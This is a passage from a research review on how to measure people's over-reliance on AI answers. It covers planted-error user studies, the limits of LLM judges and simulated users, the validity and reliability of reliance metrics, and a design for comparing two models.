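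*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment had no comparison condition in which the early suggestions were also unreliable, so it cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the ten correct suggestions at the start. The review also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong unusually often.

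Studying errors at realistic rates requires many participants. If a researcher shows each person 20 answers and alters half of them, 20 participants provide 200 encounters with an altered answer. If only one answer in 50 is altered, the same number of encounters requires 500 participants. A compromise is to show each person 19 unaltered answers and one altered answer, placed at random in the second half. This requires 200 participants and lets most of them build up a normal level of trust first. Each person then has only one chance to catch an error, so the researcher can estimate how often the group catches errors but learns almost nothing about any individual's skill.

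## Using automatic judges to detect subtle errors

An experiment that needs 200 to 500 readers for one detection rate is too slow to repeat for every new version of a model. Developers therefore often use an automatic judge, a language model or other program that scores answers in place of a person. Such a judge could be used either to find the errors in an answer or to predict whether a person would miss them.

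A judge that is good at finding errors can be useless for predicting which errors readers will miss. For example, consider a set of 100 answers with one planted error each, where most readers miss the error in 40 of them. Judge J flags all 100 answers, so its verdicts don't distinguish those 40 from the rest. Judge K flags only the 60 answers whose errors most readers catch, so it misses 40 errors but predicts perfectly which ones will mislead most readers. A developer who wants to correct answers before release needs J, while one who wants to know how often errors will mislead users needs K. Most published tests of judges measure only how well they find errors.

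### Altering answers by known amounts

Meta-evaluation is the testing of an evaluation method. A common approach is to plant errors, as in the experiments with readers, and check whether the score falls as the number of errors increases.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, whose long answers come mostly from Wikipedia. Their program paraphrased each answer, picked out its names, numbers and other details, and ranked them by importance. A language model then replaced the details, group by group, with plausible false ones. This gave five versions of each answer, from A0 with no errors to A4 with most of its details wrong.

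The researchers scored all 500 answers with three kinds of method. Language model judges graded each answer by comparing it with the correct one. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, uses a language model to split both texts into single claims and check which ones match. The third method also splits the texts into claims, but checks them with a small model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the table, a Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that the score falls in a straight line as the error level rises. Kendall's tau measures only whether the scores are in the right order.

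| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims checked by a small model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims checked by a small model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Splitting the text seems to help even with the same language model, since Llama 3.3 reached only −0.74 as a judge. But the judges had 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from a French version of the paper published in 2025, so the judges' weaker results don't show how the best current models would do.

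A strong correlation doesn't show that a method can detect a single small error either. A method that gave full marks to both A0 and A1, then 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to the next three levels, would miss every error at the lowest level. Its Pearson correlation would still be −0.97, stronger than any in the table. For subtle errors, the drop in score from A0 to A1 is more informative than the correlation.

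The levels also don't measure how much an error matters. One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. Version A1 gives the wrong date for the Declaration of Independence, and A3 has several more errors, but "British rule" becomes "Spanish rule" only in A4. Someone who just wanted the answer to the question would get it right from any of the first four versions. Methods that count claims have the same weakness. If the notice period is wrong in the tenancy answer with six claims, the other five are still right, and the answer scores the same as one with a single harmless error.

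In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good answers in five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, deleting names, adding repeated sentences, and changing numbers by random amounts, an error that often changes decisions. The judge, a compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, compared the original with the damaged answer in both orders. It preferred the original in 81.5% of its English choices and 66.0% of its Swahili ones. For English, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 63% of the time.

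These figures combine all five kinds of damage, so they don't show how often the judge noticed a changed number. They also come from only ten original answers per language, and KC notes that the test leaves out subtler factual errors. The judge's task is easier than a user's in one respect, because comparing two versions side by side shows where they differ.

### Judges scoring their own model's answers

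Developers sometimes use the same model to write answers and to judge them, which could hide errors if judges are lenient towards their own model's answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested for this leniency by putting errors into the source material instead of the answers.

They started with 300 questions and passages that answered them. For each question, a language model chose one claim that the answer depended on and changed it in every passage that stated or implied it. For example, it changed the reported rise in attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, during Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. Automatic checks then tested whether the altered passages were consistent and no longer revealed the original value. The main analysis uses the 275 questions that passed.

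GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions using the altered passages. GPT-5.4 was then shown the alterations and labelled whether each answer had adopted the false value. About half of each model's answers followed the altered passages. Most of the remaining answers avoided the claim or described the evidence as insufficient.

The same three models then judged all the answers, which made nine combinations of writer and judge. The judges saw the original passages but not the altered ones or the labels, and they looked for any factual error. Across all combinations, they flagged 83% of the answers that had adopted the false value, but only 67% of the answers that gave both the true and the false value.

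To test for leniency, Selvam and Ghosh compared verdicts on the same answer, because some models' answers are harder to judge than others:

difference = share flagged by the judge from the same model − average share flagged by the other two judges

For answers that had adopted the false value, the difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 1.7), so judges showed no general tendency to overlook planted errors in their own model's answers. The differences for individual judges were −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. These probably reflect how good each judge was overall, since Gemini caught the most errors in all three models' answers, including its own.

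When answers had avoided the false value, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than other models' answers, and the confidence interval excluded zero. This is not good evidence that judges raise fewer false alarms about their own model, because a human reviewer checked 25 of the apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, and the other three were labelling mistakes or unclear.

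Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to a mismatch between the label, which covers one claim, and the judge's task, which covers every claim. That explains why the flags were mostly right, but not why judges flagged their own model's answers less often. If the other judges' extra flags were also right, judges were missing real errors in their own model's answers. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged cases, but that sample is too small to rule out a difference of four points.

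### When the reference contradicts the judge's own answer

A judge may have the correct source and still not follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 language models to grade answers to questions from four datasets against a reference. In some cases the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so a judge that followed its instructions would accept an answer that matched the replacement and reject the correct answer.

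The table shows the accuracy of five judges on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The worst results came from judges rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the replacement. This is good evidence that the judges relied on what they would have answered, and could otherwise follow the instructions.

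In Lee and colleagues' results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, which suggests that the problem is not the fundamental limitation of language model judges they describe. Plausible replacements also did less damage than random ones, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions by 22 points instead of 49.

The fault matters most for documents with unusual terms. If most tenancy agreements required one month's notice and this one required two, a judge that relied on general knowledge could accept an answer altered to say one month. A test of well-known facts would not reveal the fault, because the judge's own answers would usually agree with the reference.

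### Several judges and known error rates

Adding judges helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, examined majority votes on five benchmarks. On HaluEval, which tests the detection of made-up content, the majority of six judges was wrong about 19% of the time. They also built a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreements and the effect of changing the judging conditions. For the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, the error rate was 8%. A developer could accept those verdicts and have people check the rest, but some errors would remain because the judges agreed on them.

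If researchers have measured a judge's error rates, they can at least correct the total. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends doing so with a method called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

share of answers with errors = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers, catches 83% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The estimated share of wrong answers is then (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.83 − 0.05), or about 9%. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the answers used to measure those rates. It doesn't estimate how many of the wrong answers users will follow.

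### The same faults shown to people and models

An automatic judge can predict which answers users will follow only if it shares people's weaknesses. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with people. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5, and gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw the comments either without a label or labelled as written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI help, or by AI with human help.

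People rated fallacious comments much higher when they believed that a human had written them, giving an average of 3.35, compared with 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Their ratings of sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly depended on the label. The models' ratings barely changed with the label.

Without a label, people rated fallacious comments about 1.4 points below sound ones, a wider gap than any of the models produced. With the human label, the gap shrank to about 0.5, narrower than for any model. A model that ignores the label detects bad reasoning more consistently, but its ratings can't be used to predict how much the label will mislead readers.

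People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, while the models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues see this difference as a reason to let models check people's judgement. It also means that a developer who used the models to choose which fallacies to warn readers about would choose the wrong ones. The study covered only faults of reasoning, so factual errors may produce a different pattern.

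Models can also disagree with people about how serious an error is. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students rate picture descriptions that each contained one wrong detail. On a scale of 0 to 100, the students rated descriptions with the wrong clothing colour about 16 points lower than those with the wrong age. GPT-4o rated the two kinds of error about equally.

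### Language models in the role of the user

Researchers can also ask a model to act as the user instead of judging the answer. Wang and Hu (2026) tried this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, using the trivia game in which people saw only an answer's opening words and chose whether to rely on it. They compared open models' choices with the published reliance rates of 50 people, for five subjects and three levels of expressed confidence.

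In the main comparison, Mistral Small matched people most closely, with reliance rates that differed from theirs by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For instance, when an agent sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while the simulated user did so 43.2% of the time. Swapping the order of the two options changed Mistral Small's rates by an average of 7.6 points.

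A simulation that gets the overall level of reliance wrong could still be useful if it showed which conditions increase reliance. Mistral Small failed at this too. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, whereas Wang and Hu calculate that a second study with people would be off by about 3.5. Assuming no difference between subjects would be off by only 4.6. Giving another model, Phi 3.5 mini, a range of user descriptions brought its overall rates closer to people's but made its errors about subjects worse. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

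Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical experiment with language models in the role of the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for real participants. Their choices also varied far less than those of real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. A developer who relied on these simulations would have missed much of the difficulty that people had.

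Simulated users also differ from people in customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. A user who seldom objects may let through errors that some people would question. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user.

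Realistic conversation is poor evidence that a simulation makes realistic decisions. A simulated tenant could write exactly like a real one but never sign for the wrong date when a real tenant might. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests, among other things, whether a judge can tell simulated messages from real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated decisions with real purchases, which is closer to what we need to measure reliance.

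Training simulated users on human data narrows the gap between them and real users. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two chatbots to answer exam questions. They trained a simulated user on some of this data and tested it on questions left out of the training. Training raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points. But this required a large user study, and a simulated user can match people's overall accuracy without accepting the same wrong answers.

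### What a judge would have to show

Before an automatic judge could replace a user panel, it would have to predict what share of people will follow each error, tested on errors and answers not used to develop it. Agreement with human ratings of quality is not enough, because those ratings record people's opinions rather than their decisions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also argues that such ratings are often inconsistent.

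Comparing the judge's predictions with a second panel's results and with a constant guess of the average would show whether they are good enough. Suppose 100 people read each altered answer and about 40% follow the error. A second panel of the same size would differ from the first by about 5.5 percentage points per answer through chance alone. If the first panel's rates lie 15 points from their average, predicting that average every time would be off by 15 points. A judge with an error of about 5 points could replace the second panel, while one with an error near 15 would be no more accurate than predicting the average.

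The judge would also have to predict how often people reject correct answers, because otherwise it could not distinguish careful readers from suspicious ones. If adding a source, a hedge or a label changed people's behaviour, the judge's predictions would have to change too. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, a judge that perfectly matched readers who saw no label would still have been badly wrong about readers who saw the human label.

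An automatic judge that works for one group of people might not work for another. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in four countries and found the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American English. A developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison with people when the audience changes or when a new model replaces the judge or the system that writes the answers.

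None of the judges or simulated users described here has passed such a test, but they can still make user studies cheaper by checking the material first. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, the judges found real errors that nobody had planted. Such errors in a supposedly clean answer would distort any comparison between readers of the clean and altered versions.

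## Checking that the metrics are valid and reliable

Before people use a reliance metric to choose between models or to test an automatic judge, they need evidence that the metric works. A metric is valid for a purpose if the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from it, such as that one model's users will make fewer mistakes at work than another's. It is reliable if researchers get similar results when they repeat the measurement and nothing relevant has changed. A reliable metric can still be invalid. For example, a user who accepts every answer will have the same agreement fraction each week, but researchers can't tell from it whether that user could spot an error.

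### Five tests for a metric

Developers of psychological tests look for several kinds of evidence, and five of them matter most here:

- **Content validity:** the metric covers what it claims to cover. A score for "appropriate reliance" that counts only accepted errors fails, because it leaves out rejected right answers.
- **Convergent validity:** it agrees with other measures of the same thing. People who catch planted errors in advice about a tenancy should also tend to catch them in advice about a phone contract.
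- **Discriminant validity:** it stays distinct from measures of other things, such as general trust or skill. If a reliance score ranks people in the same order as a medical exam, it is probably measuring medical knowledge.
- **Predictive validity:** it forecasts behaviour outside the study. Someone with a high RSR in the laboratory should be more likely than others to reject a wrong answer at work.
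- **Test–retest reliability:** it gives a similar score when the same person takes the test again.

Many reliance metrics have weak content validity because they record only the final decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect the decision. All 18 studies in their summary table examined the last step, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. A metric based only on the final decision gives the same score to someone who rejects a wrong answer on a hunch and someone who rejects it after checking, although the hunch may fail on a more convincing error.

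Most experiments also require participants to answer every question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) let people decline to answer, and found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to do so, although the advice was usually wrong. People with access to the advice answered more questions and were right less often. An experiment that required an answer could not have measured this drop in willingness to decline.

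A reliance metric can lack discriminant validity because of how it is defined. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people judged listings from the German market with an AI system's advice. With only two possible verdicts, following right advice and overriding wrong advice both produce the right verdict, so the researchers' "appropriate reliance" equals the final accuracy of the person and AI together. An expert who ignored the advice would score very well. The researchers therefore also counted separately how often people followed right advice, followed wrong advice, overrode right advice and overrode wrong advice.

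The opposite problem is a score that measures the AI's skill instead of the person's. In a test of how well people work with AI, a candidate might pass by submitting the chatbot's output. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut a question's "AI floor". They estimate it before using a question and again whenever the model changes. In their grading tests, one in 155 candidates who simply copied the chatbot's output reached the passing standard.

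Retesting is easier for a questionnaire than for an experiment. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a 13-item scale that its developers gave twice to 92 people, one week apart, and twice to another 122, two weeks apart. An experimenter can't show people the same wrong answer twice, because they may remember it, so the second session needs new questions of equal difficulty. Any difference between the two sets of questions will look like instability in the people.

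More questions make scores steadier. If reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, the standard formula that Peh and colleagues give for a test made k times as long is:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Suppose a score based on six wrong answers has a reliability of 0.3. With 24 wrong answers, the reliability would rise to 0.63, which is still low for a decision about one person.

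### Questionnaires and behaviour

Questionnaires are easy to administer, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included at least one subjective measure, most often confidence or trust. Such answers can replace observed behaviour only if the two measures agree (convergent validity), and most of the evidence suggests that they don't.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which people rated their own AI skills and took a test of AI knowledge. Across 2,765 people, the correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire with German-speaking adults, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. They also measured knowledge rather than reliance. But if people can't accurately rate their own knowledge of AI, their ratings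 of how carefully they use it also need checking.

In one of these studies, of 514 adults, scores on a knowledge test called AICOS correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at 0.04 with self-ratings, which is the pattern test developers hope for. Researchers rarely report such correlations for reliance metrics. They could obtain them by giving the same people two sets of planted errors, a trust questionnaire and a test of subject knowledge.

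Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between cars using either ordinary search or a search tool based on a language model. They were more satisfied with the language model even when their decisions were less accurate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

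In the hotel-review experiment and two others described earlier, people who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. A trust questionnaire score may therefore give some indication of how readily a person accepts AI answers, but none of these experiments suggests that it measures how well the person judges them.

### Participants and systems in the experiments

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mainly laypeople and online workers, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. The studies averaged about 309 participants, enough to estimate a group's behaviour fairly precisely. But about 45% of them gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise, and the researchers acknowledged such limits in half of the studies. A precise estimate of how online workers judge law-school questions for a small bonus may be a poor guide to how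 lawyers treat a model's summary of a case.

In seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI system by writing or selecting its answers in advance. This let them control where the errors appeared, but participants were responding to errors that a researcher considered plausible, and real models may fail differently.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that little research has tested whether the metrics are valid across different fields. They suggest giving similar people different kinds of tasks and checking whether a metric produces similar results. So far the most common evidence for RAIR, RSR and the over-reliance rate is that their formulas match a sensible definition. That supports their content validity, but the other four tests require data.

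### Whether a first answer changes reliance

Twenty of the 22 studies used the two-step protocol, so if answering first changes people's behaviour, it affects most of the evidence. The re-analysis of the 2021 re-arrest experiment suggested that answering first might change behaviour. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw an AI system's estimates from the start, and the other saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis.

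The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses. They also found the AI less useful. In signal detection terms, answering first seems mainly to have made them stricter about agreeing with the AI. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its answers from the start improved their performance only marginally, because they also adopted its errors. The effect was minimal for life-threatening findings. It may also be smaller in routine work, because the researchers deliberately chose many X-rays on which experts disagreed.

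A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. People without help got 33.0% right. Those who could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right, and those who were invited to answer alone before getting the same help got 66.7% right. Only 38.5% of the last group's first answers were right, so most of the gain came after they could consult ChatGPT. They clicked on an average of 1.33 questions, compared with 0.63 in the group with immediate access.

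ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so this experiment can't show whether answering first helps people resist mistakes. The researchers excluded 20 of their 150 recruits, mostly for inconsistent reports about using ChatGPT. The group without ChatGPT ended with 50 people and the other two with 41 and 39, so most or all of the exclusions probably came from the ChatGPT groups. This imbalance could have distorted the comparison.

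The two results are compatible. The radiologists were shown the AI's estimates and gave them less weight after committing to their own. The puzzle solvers had to ask for help, and trying the puzzle first may have made them want it. The form of the advice can also matter. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people usually follow wrong advice less often after making their own decision. In the paper's experiment, this benefit seemed to disappear when the AI explained why the person's choice was worse than the AI's.

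Bo and colleagues defend the two-step protocol by arguing that people who see the advice alongside the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can artificially increase over-reliance. The protocol fairly represents a student who tries a problem and then checks with a chatbot. But when someone pastes in a question without thinking about it, their low engagement is part of what researchers need to measure, and the protocol removes it.

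Researchers can test whether answering first changes reliance by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer before seeing the model's answer and the other half to see it immediately. They can compare final accuracy and the over-reliance and under-reliance rates between the two groups, but they can calculate RAIR and RSR only for the group that answered first, because both metrics require an initial answer. If the rates differ, the results from the answer-first group apply only to users who form their own answer before asking the model.

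### Signs of over-reliance during a chat

Researchers can avoid asking people for a first answer by recording what they do while they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people, mostly students, do three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false claims about the trip, and to defend them if challenged.

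For the article and the trip, a person's over-reliance score was the share of the planted errors that ended up in their work. For the ranking, it depended on how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar stretches. They kept the 54 groups, out of 154, that were consistently associated with a particular level of over-reliance in new data. Eighteen of these had clearly high or low scores, and from them the researchers described five patterns:

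| Behaviour | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | five or six times a minute, without editing | one to three times a minute, often with edits |
| Reading the task | no distinct pattern | careful reading at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | before each step of the ranking | once, then working alone |
| Moving around the page | fast scrolling, long blocks of text | small edits at precise places |
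| Pausing before a question | long pause, follow-up question, then acceptance | no distinct pattern |

Some of these links follow almost automatically from how the score is defined. Pasting a paragraph that contains a planted error nearly amounts to keeping the error, so copying was bound to go with high scores. The link between careful reading of the task and the score is more informative, because participants often did this reading within the first 20 seconds, before the chatbot could have influenced them much.

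The scores also have a content validity problem, because they divide the errors in a person's work by all the errors planted, including any the person never saw. Someone who wrote a very short summary would keep few errors even if they noticed none. The researchers also set the time limit so that people would need the chatbot's help, so fast copying may partly reflect the deadline.

Each short stretch got the person's score for the whole task, so the data can't show that someone was over-relying at the moment they pasted something. Some patterns came from few people, such as the pause before a question, which came from nine. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. A product that interrupted users whenever they copied text would therefore be using an untested predictor, and would also interrupt people who paste first and check afterwards.

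### Checking in real conversations

Laboratory tasks can't show how often people question answers in ordinary use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, by Biswas and Lin, examines 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from one collection of conversations that people shared publicly and another from people who had agreed to have their chats recorded. A language model labelled each next message as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "What is your source?"), challenging it, or none of these.

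Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs in which they responded to something that could be checked. These replies were concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%).

Because the replies are clustered within conversations, they carry less information than the same number of independent replies. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between conversations, was 0.207. A standard correction divides the number of replies by 1 + (replies per conversation − 1) × this correlation. With this correction, 1,000 replies from 100 conversations of ten replies each carry about as much information as 350 independent replies.

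The clustering can also make questioning look like a habit. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies only within the same conversation. Evidently some users ask more questions throughout, or some topics prompt more of them, and questioning one answer raises the chance of questioning the next by much less than 25.5 points.

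The labels have been only partly validated. One person reviewed 200 replies that the program had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many such replies the program missed, or whether two people would apply the labels the same way.

Even perfect labels would not measure reliance, because the data don't include which answers were right, so a challenge may be a correction or a mistake. Users who open another website and then carry on count as accepting the answer, and those who leave without replying don't appear at all. The only checking that does appear is when users question the chatbot that gave the answer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the nine people who paused and then asked the chatbot a follow-up question scored high on over-reliance because it defended its errors. A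 rise in visible checking is therefore weak evidence that users are making better decisions.

### Four weeks instead of one session

Most reliance experiments last less than an hour, but Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). They recruited 105 people, 67 of whom completed all three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Each session ended with new items, which they judged without help.

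The chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in the first session and by 21.3 points on average over the month. But in week 4, people's accuracy on new items they judged alone after the chat was 15.3 points lower than in week 0. A study that ended after one session would have missed this decline.

People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones. Nearly all of the decline in accuracy came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed. If people had just become more likely to call any item real, they would have got more of the real items right.

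The cause is less clear. Accuracy before people talked to the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The larger decline appeared only right after people had used the chatbot, so it could reflect tiredness or a temporary dependence more than a lasting loss of skill. The study also had no group that judged the news for a month without AI. The 15-point drop is relative to people's performance after their first chat, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as relative to their performance before the study started.

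MIT News also reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving as their performance declined. This refers to 18 people whose written comments became more positive about the chatbot. The paper reports the decline only for the whole group, so these 18 people's accuracy may not have fallen. The way the researchers sorted comments into five types also has a validity problem, because they quote the same answers from one participant, P48, as an example of both growing scepticism of the AI and growing dependence on it.

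The study did not measure reliance on wrong answers, because the team had removed in advance the six items that the chatbot misjudged. Participants who were wrong at first changed their minds in 81% of conversations, a RAIR of about 0.81. A month-long study that included some wrong answers could show whether RSR falls as people get used to a model that is usually right.

Researchers can also track how trust changes within one session. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people solve a series of problems with AI advice. After each problem, they learn whether they and the AI were right, then rate their trust from 0 to 10. The ratings show how trust changes after each success or failure, but not how it changes over weeks.

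### A procedure for comparing two models

A developer who wants to know which of two models its users will rely on more appropriately can combine these lessons as follows:

1. **Fix the users and the stakes.** Recruit people like the intended users and offer everyone the same reward. In the experiment on saying "I don't know", paying for accuracy reduced how often people sought and followed AI advice, so a difference in pay could look like a difference between models.
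2. **Measure each model's error rate without users.** Use a large sample of the questions that the intended users actually ask. Then choose how many wrong answers to show in the experiment, keeping the number as close to the real rate as the budget allows.
3. **Randomise the model and the correctness of each answer.** Assign each person to one model. For every question, prepare a right and a wrong answer from each model, and let chance decide which one the person sees.
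4. **Include users and questions as separate sources of variation** in the analysis.
5. **Repeat the comparison** with new people and new questions, and bring some of the first participants back for another session.
6. **Check the result against a later real task.**

The wrong answers in the third step can be the models' own mistakes or planted ones. Using a model's own mistakes shows how easily people notice its typical errors. Planting the same error in both models' answers isolates the effect of how each model writes. A thorough comparison would use both kinds.

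For the fourth step, the analyst can use the function z from signal detection theory:

z(chance of accepting an answer) = baseline + model + correctness + (model × correctness) + user + question

The correctness term is d′ for the first model's users, and the model × correctness term is the difference in d′ between the two models' users. The user and question terms account for people who accept nearly everything and for errors that nearly everyone misses. A fuller version would also let d′ vary between people and between questions.

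Without the question term, a developer can mistake luck in the choice of questions for a difference between models. Suppose the gap in acceptance between the models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average gap then has a standard error of 4.7 points with ten questions and 2.4 points with 40, however many people take part. Peh and colleagues add that a model may answer the same question differently each time, so the developer should also collect several answers to each question from each model.

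### Models that are wrong 2% of the time

The number of errors matters as much as the number of questions. Suppose users accept 40% of one model's wrong answers and 30% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 350 encounters with a wrong answer per model. If each person reads 20 answers, the numbers are as follows:

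| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers per person | Answers needed per model | People needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 on average | about 18,800 | about 940 |
| 5% | 1 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 20% | 4 | 2,800 | 140 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,960 | 98 |

The figures are based on an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, so ten wrong answers per person provide less than ten times as much information as one. At an error rate of 2%, two thirds of participants would see no wrong answers. The researcher must therefore either recruit almost 1,900 people for the two models or add errors to the answers.

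If the researcher adds errors, weighting the results by the real error rates can change which model looks better. Suppose model P is wrong 2% of the time, and its users accept 60% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. Model Q is wrong 4% of the time, and its users accept 25% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. In a test where half of the answers are wrong, Q looks better, because its users make 175 mistakes per 1,000 answers and P's users make 325. At the models' real error rates, P looks better. Its users make 61 mistakes per 1,000 answers (accepting 12 wrong answers and rejecting 49 right ones), while Q's users make 106 (accepting 10 and rejecting 96).

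As with the hotel reviews, weighting assumes that people behave the same way however many errors they see. The researcher can partly test this by giving a smaller group of people a set of answers with the real error rate. That group will see too few wrong answers to compare how often people accept them, but the researcher can still check whether people accept a larger share of the right answers when errors are rare.

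### Checking a metric against later behaviour

Researchers leave out the last step in the procedure more often than any other. A company could randomly assign consenting staff to use one of two models for a month. A reviewer who doesn't know which model each person used could then look for errors in a sample of the finished work. If Q scored better on the laboratory metric but the work done with Q contained more errors, the metric would have failed in the setting that mattered.

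Some evidence of this kind exists for knowledge tests. Verí describes GLAT, a test of knowledge about generative AI, which predicted people's performance on tasks with such a system better than their own ratings of their skill did. The tasks were part of a study, so the result supports the test but doesn't show what people do at work. A developer could collect similar evidence for RSR by checking whether people with high scores later catch more real errors than equally knowledgeable people with low scores.

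### One score or a profile of scores

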